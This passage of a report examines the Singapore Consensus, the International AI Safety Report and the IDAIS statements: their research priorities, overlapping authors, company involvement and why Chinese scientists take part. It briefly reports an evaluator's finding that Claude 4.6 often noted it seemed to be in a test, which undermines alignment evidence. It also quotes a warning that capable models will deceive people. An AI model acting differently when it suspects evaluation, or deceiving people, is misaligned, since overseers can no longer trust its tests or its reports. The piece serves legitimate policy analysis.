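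Neither edition of the Singapore Consensus explains what happened when participants disagreed. The text is meant to contain "points of broad consensus", so the coordinators presumably softened or cut whatever too many people disliked. Unlike the Report, the Singapore Consensus has no published rule for recording dissent.

Singapore's government is also more closely involved in writing the Consensus than Britain's is in writing the Report. British officials organise and coordinate the Report, but none is credited as a writer. IMDA staff sit on the Consensus's committee, coordinate the writing and supply most of the secretariat, and Liaw both coordinates the writing and serves in the secretariat. About a fifth of the 94 contributors listed in 2026 work for Singaporean universities, public agencies or AI safety groups. The best defence of this arrangement is that the Consensus covers technical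 research, so the government has less reason to slant the text than it would if the subject were regulation. All three lead writers also come from outside the government.

### What are the research priorities?

The 2025 edition sorts research into three areas:

- Risk assessment: measuring how likely and how severe a harm might be.
- Development: specifying what a system should do, building it to do that, and checking the result.
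- Control: monitoring a system after release and intervening when it goes wrong.

The 2026 edition adds a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing society for failures and misuse that people fail to prevent. The 2025 edition had covered this topic in a short section within the area of control. Bengio and colleagues made it a separate area because incidents of misuse had grown and they concluded that prevention alone was not enough. It now includes tracking AI models and agents in circulation, reporting serious incidents, and finding ways to identify agents so that people can trace their actions.

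Two of the developments behind the 2026 priorities made prevention look inadequate. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. They also write that new models had increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%.

Testing had also become harder. The evaluation company Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and concluded that the results were not reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was, because it so often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Bengio and colleagues therefore want research on tests that still work when a model recognises them.

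The Singapore Consensus leaves out policy research, which makes agreement easier. So does its attention to what both editions call "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that competitors can share without giving up much. Both editions give the example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on aviation safety. The drawback is that the document doesn't address the hardest questions, such as whether anyone should build a particular system at all. The first edition acknowledges that technical solutions are "necessary but not sufficient" for safety.

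### What part do company staff play?

Company employees are named contributors to the Singapore Consensus, whereas companies appear in the Report mainly as reviewers. Bengio and colleagues list ten contributors from nine large developers for the 2026 edition of the Consensus: two from Anthropic and one each from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. The first edition had contributors from all five Western companies but from no Chinese developer. No company employee coordinated the writing in either year, although Meserole's seat on the 2026 committee gives the industry representation there.

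Companies had the most influence on the 2026 companion report, which covers how to manage the risks of AI agents. It sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent only the access it needs, keeping records that outsiders can audit, and making sure people can interrupt the agent. For each principle, the report describes current practice, using information from leading developers.

This has an obvious conflict of interest, because companies that help define good practice may define it as what they already do. But leaving them out would not have worked, since they run the most advanced agents and much of what they have learned is unpublished. The writers limit the problem somewhat by including academic research and rules from the United States, China, Singapore and the EU, and by saying where the evidence is thin, especially for groups of agents that work together. They also write in the main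 report that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, which is unflattering to some of the contributors' employers.

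## Which names recur, and why do Chinese scientists take part?

Ten people have a named role in all three series, including the four who convened the first IDAIS meeting: Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. The table also includes three prominent figures who took part in two of the series (Geoffrey Hinton, Xue Lan and Max Tegmark) and three people who helped write both the Report and the Singapore Consensus. The table covers the London statement only for the four conveners. "Committee" means Singapore's planning committee in 2025 and its steering committee in 2026.

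| Person | IDAIS statements signed | Role in the Report | Role in the Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | All five | Chair | Committee, both years |
| Stuart Russell | All five | Senior Adviser, 2024–2026 | Committee, both years |
| Andrew Yao | All five | Senior Adviser, 2024–2026 | Committee, 2026 |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | All five | Senior Adviser, 2024–2026 | Committee, both years |
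| Dawn Song | Oxford, Beijing, possibly Venice | Senior Adviser, 2024 and 2025 | Committee, both years |
| Zeng Yi | Oxford, Beijing, Venice | China's nominee, 2024–2026 | Contributor, 2025 |
| Adam Gleave | Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai | Informal reviewer, 2026 | Contributor, both years |
| Dan Hendrycks | Shanghai | Thanked in 2024; informal reviewer, 2026 | Contributor, both years |
| Benjamin Prud'homme | Venice, Shanghai | Secretariat, 2024–2026 | Contributor, 2025 |
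| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Shanghai | Informal reviewer, 2026 | Contributor, 2025 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai | Senior Adviser, 2025 and 2026 | None |
| Xue Lan | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai | None | Committee, both years |
| Max Tegmark | Oxford, Shanghai | None | Committee, both years; writing coordinator, 2025 |
| Stephen Casper | None | Writer, 2024–2026 | Writing coordinator, 2025; lead writer, 2026 |
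| Sören Mindermann | None | Scientific lead, 2024 and 2025; adviser to the Chair, 2026 | Writing coordinator, 2025; lead writer, 2026 |
| Kwan Yee Ng | None | Writer, 2024–2026 | Contributor, 2025; writing coordinator, 2026 |

According to IDAIS's archived lists, 58 people signed at least one of its first four statements, and 30 of them signed only one. Seven signed all four, if Zhang's Venice signature counts. They are the four conveners plus Gleave, Fynn Heide and Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University.

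IDAIS signatories are much more common on the steering committee of the Singapore process than among its ordinary contributors. Eight of the 14 members of the 2026 committee had signed at least one of the first four IDAIS statements: Bengio, Russell, Yao, Zhang, Xue, Song, Tegmark and Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI. A ninth member, Zhou Bowen, attended the Shanghai dialogue but is not listed as a signatory. Of the 94 people whom Bengio and colleagues list as ordinary contributors, only nine had signed. The 2025 committee had an even higher share of signatories, with six among its eight members.

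None of the seven people who coordinated the writing in 2026 is on those four IDAIS lists. Casper, Mindermann and Ng came from the Report's team. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the second Report, and two of its three chapter leads also contributed to the 2026 Consensus. So the Report and the Singapore Consensus have writers in common, and IDAIS's best-known signatories also took part in both.

### Do three documents make three findings?

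The same people helped produce all three series, and the documents draw on each other, so a warning that appears in all three is not the independent conclusion of three scientific bodies. The *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) uses the Report's definition of general-purpose AI, models its structure on the Report's and refers readers to the Report's chapters. If the Report overstated or missed a risk, the *Singapore Consensus* would probably repeat the mistake.

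The best defense of this overlap is that the documents answer different questions and nobody designed them to check one another, so the same experts can reasonably work on all of them. Readers can also look up the research that the Report cites, whoever compiled the Report. Many other people have had a chance to object, since 78 of the 94 contributors to the 2026 Consensus have no named role in the Report or on the first four IDAIS lists.

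This reply is convincing about the evidence but less so about the judgements. No study can settle which risks deserve the most space or which research should come first, and on those questions a small group drafted the text that everyone else commented on. The three series are better treated as one body of opinion, examined by several sets of reviewers, than as three separate findings. The UN panel is not a fully independent check either, since Bengio co-chairs it.

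### How many participants work in mainland China?

In the counts below, each person's country is that of the institution listed beside their name or, for a company, its headquarters. Hong Kong does not count as mainland China. People who list no institution are counted under the country they are known to come from, which matters mainly for Fu Ying, the former Chinese vice foreign minister. The Report's totals cover the Chair and his advisers, the Expert Advisory Panel, the writers and the Senior Advisers. The Singapore totals cover the committee, the writing coordinators and the contributors. Neither set of totals includes the secretariat.

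| Document | In mainland China | Everyone listed | Share | Writers in mainland China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS-Oxford, 2023 | 4 | 19 | 21% | Not public |
| IDAIS-Beijing, 2024 | 13 | 24 | 54% | Not public |
| IDAIS-Venice, 2024 | 11 | 31 | 35% | Not public |
| IDAIS-Shanghai, 2025 | 15 | 32 | 47% | Not public |
| First full Report, 2025 | 4 | 96 | 4% | 1 of 30 |
| Second full Report, 2026 | 4 | 92 | 4% | 1 of 33 |
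| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | 15 | 113 | 13% | 0 of 5 |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | 21 | 115 | 18% | 2 of 7 |

A count by nationality would look different. Tsinghua AIR describes Ya-Qin Zhang as a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which suggests he is not a Chinese citizen. A person's listed institution can also change. HongJiang Zhang signed three IDAIS statements as chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, but the 2025 Singapore list gives his affiliation as the company WIZ.AI, so he counts as mainland-based in the first series and not in the second.

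IDAIS comes closest to an equal meeting of Chinese and Western scientists, though the balance depends on the venue. About half the signatories were from mainland China in Beijing and Shanghai, and a much smaller share were in Oxford and Venice. Western signatories numbered 15 in Oxford, 10 in Beijing, 18 in Venice and 17 in Shanghai. The only other signatories were one person from Singapore in Beijing and two in Venice.

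In every edition of the Report, the only mainland participants are the same four people. Zeng is the government's nominee, Yao and Zhang are Senior Advisers, and Ng is a writer. Ng works for Concordia AI, as does Oskar Galeev, a lead writer of the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Every credited writer from a mainland institution, across both series, comes from this one small organisation.

Chinese scientists mostly comment on drafts that others have written. This is probably more because Bengio recruits mostly from institutions in North America and Europe than because anyone excludes them.

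### Which institutions do they come from?

Twenty-five people from mainland China signed at least one of the first four IDAIS statements. They work for a fairly small set of institutions:

- **Tsinghua University** has six signatories, more than any other institution. Yao, Zhang and Xue each head a school or institute there.
- **The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute**, Yao's other institute, has two more signatories, Xu Wei and He Tianxing, who also work at Tsinghua.
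- **The Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI)** and the **Shanghai AI Laboratory** have three signatories each. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes both as state-backed laboratories that anchor AI research in their cities.
- **The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)** sent two people to Shanghai in 2025 and two to Singapore in 2026. ChinaTalk's *Where’s China’s AI Safety Institute?* calls it quasi-governmental.
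- **Companies** account for five, from Zhipu AI, ByteDance, RealAI, Stepfun and an investment firm.

The rest are Tse, Fu Ying, Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and three professors at Peking and Fudan universities.

Few of these people work directly for the government, but most work for public universities or state-backed laboratories, so a complete break with official policy would be risky for them. Fu Ying, the signatory with the clearest diplomatic background, signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. She can explain a proposal to Chinese officials in their own terms better than a computer scientist can.

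Several of the same institutions belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which China presents abroad as its counterpart to the American and British safety institutes. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a study by the American think tank IAPS, describes CnAISDA as a network of existing bodies. Its leaders include Yao, Xue and Zeng, all IDAIS signatories.

### Why do they take part?

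Chinese scientists may take part because they believe the risk is real, because they want to reach officials, because they want standing abroad for themselves or for China, or because their government already favours international cooperation on AI.

#### Conviction

Zeng and Zhang had taken public positions on AI risk before IDAIS existed. In May 2023 Zhang signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zeng signed it too, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), and he signed the 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. He later said that a superintelligent system might see humans "as humans see ants".

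Yao gave his best-known warning in June 2025: "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people," as quoted by MIRI. A month later he signed the Shanghai statement, which was about deception.

MIRI is an American nonprofit that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so it had a reason to collect encouraging quotations and leave out others. The quotations are still good evidence of what these three men say in public, but they are much weaker evidence about the other 22 mainland signatories.

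#### Access to officials

Both dialogues in China led to meetings with senior officials. In the announcement of the Venice statement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, Zhang said that IDAIS statements had served as "a critical and credible source of references for many governments", including China's, in making policy. He named no policy, and as a convener he had an interest in claiming that the statements were influential. But the remark shows that he sees influencing governments as part of their purpose.

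By taking part, the Chinese scientists gain support for their case at home, since a proposal carries more weight with Hinton's and Bengio's names on it. Yao and Zhang were already making such a case at a conference in July 2024, where, according to ChinaTalk, they publicly urged China to set up its own AI safety institute and join the network that other countries were forming. Access alone is a weak explanation for the senior Chinese participants, because Fu Ying and Xue hardly need foreign scientists to arrange meetings in Beijing. It better explains why Western scientists travel there.

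#### Standing abroad

DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) says that the international network of safety institutes initially left China out, and that China then positioned CnAISDA to be included in international discussions. The IDAIS signatories who lead CnAISDA were useful for this because foreign scientists already knew and trusted them. Their universities benefit as well. Tsinghua AIR's headline about the London dialogue named Bengio first, then Yao and Zhang, and the page had a photograph of the four conveners in the front row.

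#### Agreement with state policy

Chinese leaders now use much of the same language as the statements. MIRI quotes Xi Jinping telling the World AI Conference in July 2026 that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". A year earlier, Premier Li Qiang called for a global governance framework "as soon as possible". A Chinese scientist who signs a statement on loss of control therefore takes little political risk.

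Chinese officials have publicly raised concerns about AI since at least July 2023, when China's ambassador to the UN warned against it becoming "a runaway wild horse". Zeng addressed the Security Council the same month. In October, days before IDAIS released its Oxford statement, the foreign ministry proposed discussing an international body to govern AI. In summer 2024, the Communist Party leadership called for "oversight systems" for AI safety. ChinaTalk notes that the call appeared in a passage about large-scale threats to the public, such as natural disasters.

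### What evidence separates the explanations?

The timing gives some evidence that the scientists take part out of conviction. Zhang signed the extinction statement two months before the ambassador's speech and more than a year before the party's decision. Even in early 2025 there may have been no settled policy for the scientists to follow. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* describes CnAISDA as a loose network without a secretariat or executive body, and suggests that the government had not fully decided on its approach. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) also presents CnAISDA as something the scientists built. That account is not entirely an outsider's, because Singer later wrote for the second Report and Elmgren contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus.

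A better test is whether the scientists support positions that hurt their own side, since people who only want approval avoid doing so. The 2023 pause letter does not pass this test, because American companies were ahead at the time and a pause would have held them back more than their Chinese rivals. The London statement does better, because Yao and Zhang joined its call to delay the release of some models and to filter dangerous biology out of the training data of open-weight ones. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so these measures would affect them heavily.

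The institutions' actions also matter. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese companies that made safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them, although it calls compliance elsewhere patchy too. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, however, worked with Concordia AI to publish a risk management plan and the results of its own tests of frontier models. That takes much more effort than signing a statement, so it is better evidence of serious concern.

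Whether people sign when they have no meeting with officials to gain is another clue to why they take part. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI and Tse both signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public petition, as individuals.

Motives probably differ from person to person. Conviction is the best explanation for Yao, Zhang and Zeng, who have repeatedly voiced alarm, and Zhang and Zeng did so early. Agreement with state policy is enough to explain the presence of CAICT's staff, whose employer works closely with the government. All four explanations fit the company executives, and the public evidence does not favour any of them. Conviction and official policy currently lead to the same position, so a clearer answer would require a public dispute in which a signatory had to choose between them.

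### Who is missing?

No serving US federal official signed any of the first four IDAIS statements or appears on either Singapore list. Officials from Britain, the European Union, Japan and South Korea took part in Singapore in both years. The US government does discuss AI safety with China, however. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two governments agreed to keep talking and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. American officials seem to prefer direct talks to documents that scientists write.

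Leading Chinese developers take part inconsistently. After Zhipu AI dropped out, Bengio and colleagues list no Chinese company among the reviewers of the second Report. DeepSeek, whose R1 model the Report noted in January 2025, is on none of the lists. According to AI Frontiers, it was also absent when other Chinese companies renewed their safety commitments in 2025.

Most of the Global South is missing from the dialogues. None of the 58 signatories on the first four IDAIS lists represents an institution in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or the Middle East. The Report's advisory panel includes nominees from countries such as Brazil, India and Kenya, but apart from Ng, every writer of the second edition who lists an institution works for one in North America or Europe. By contrast, the UN panel has members from all five UN regions, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members* page.
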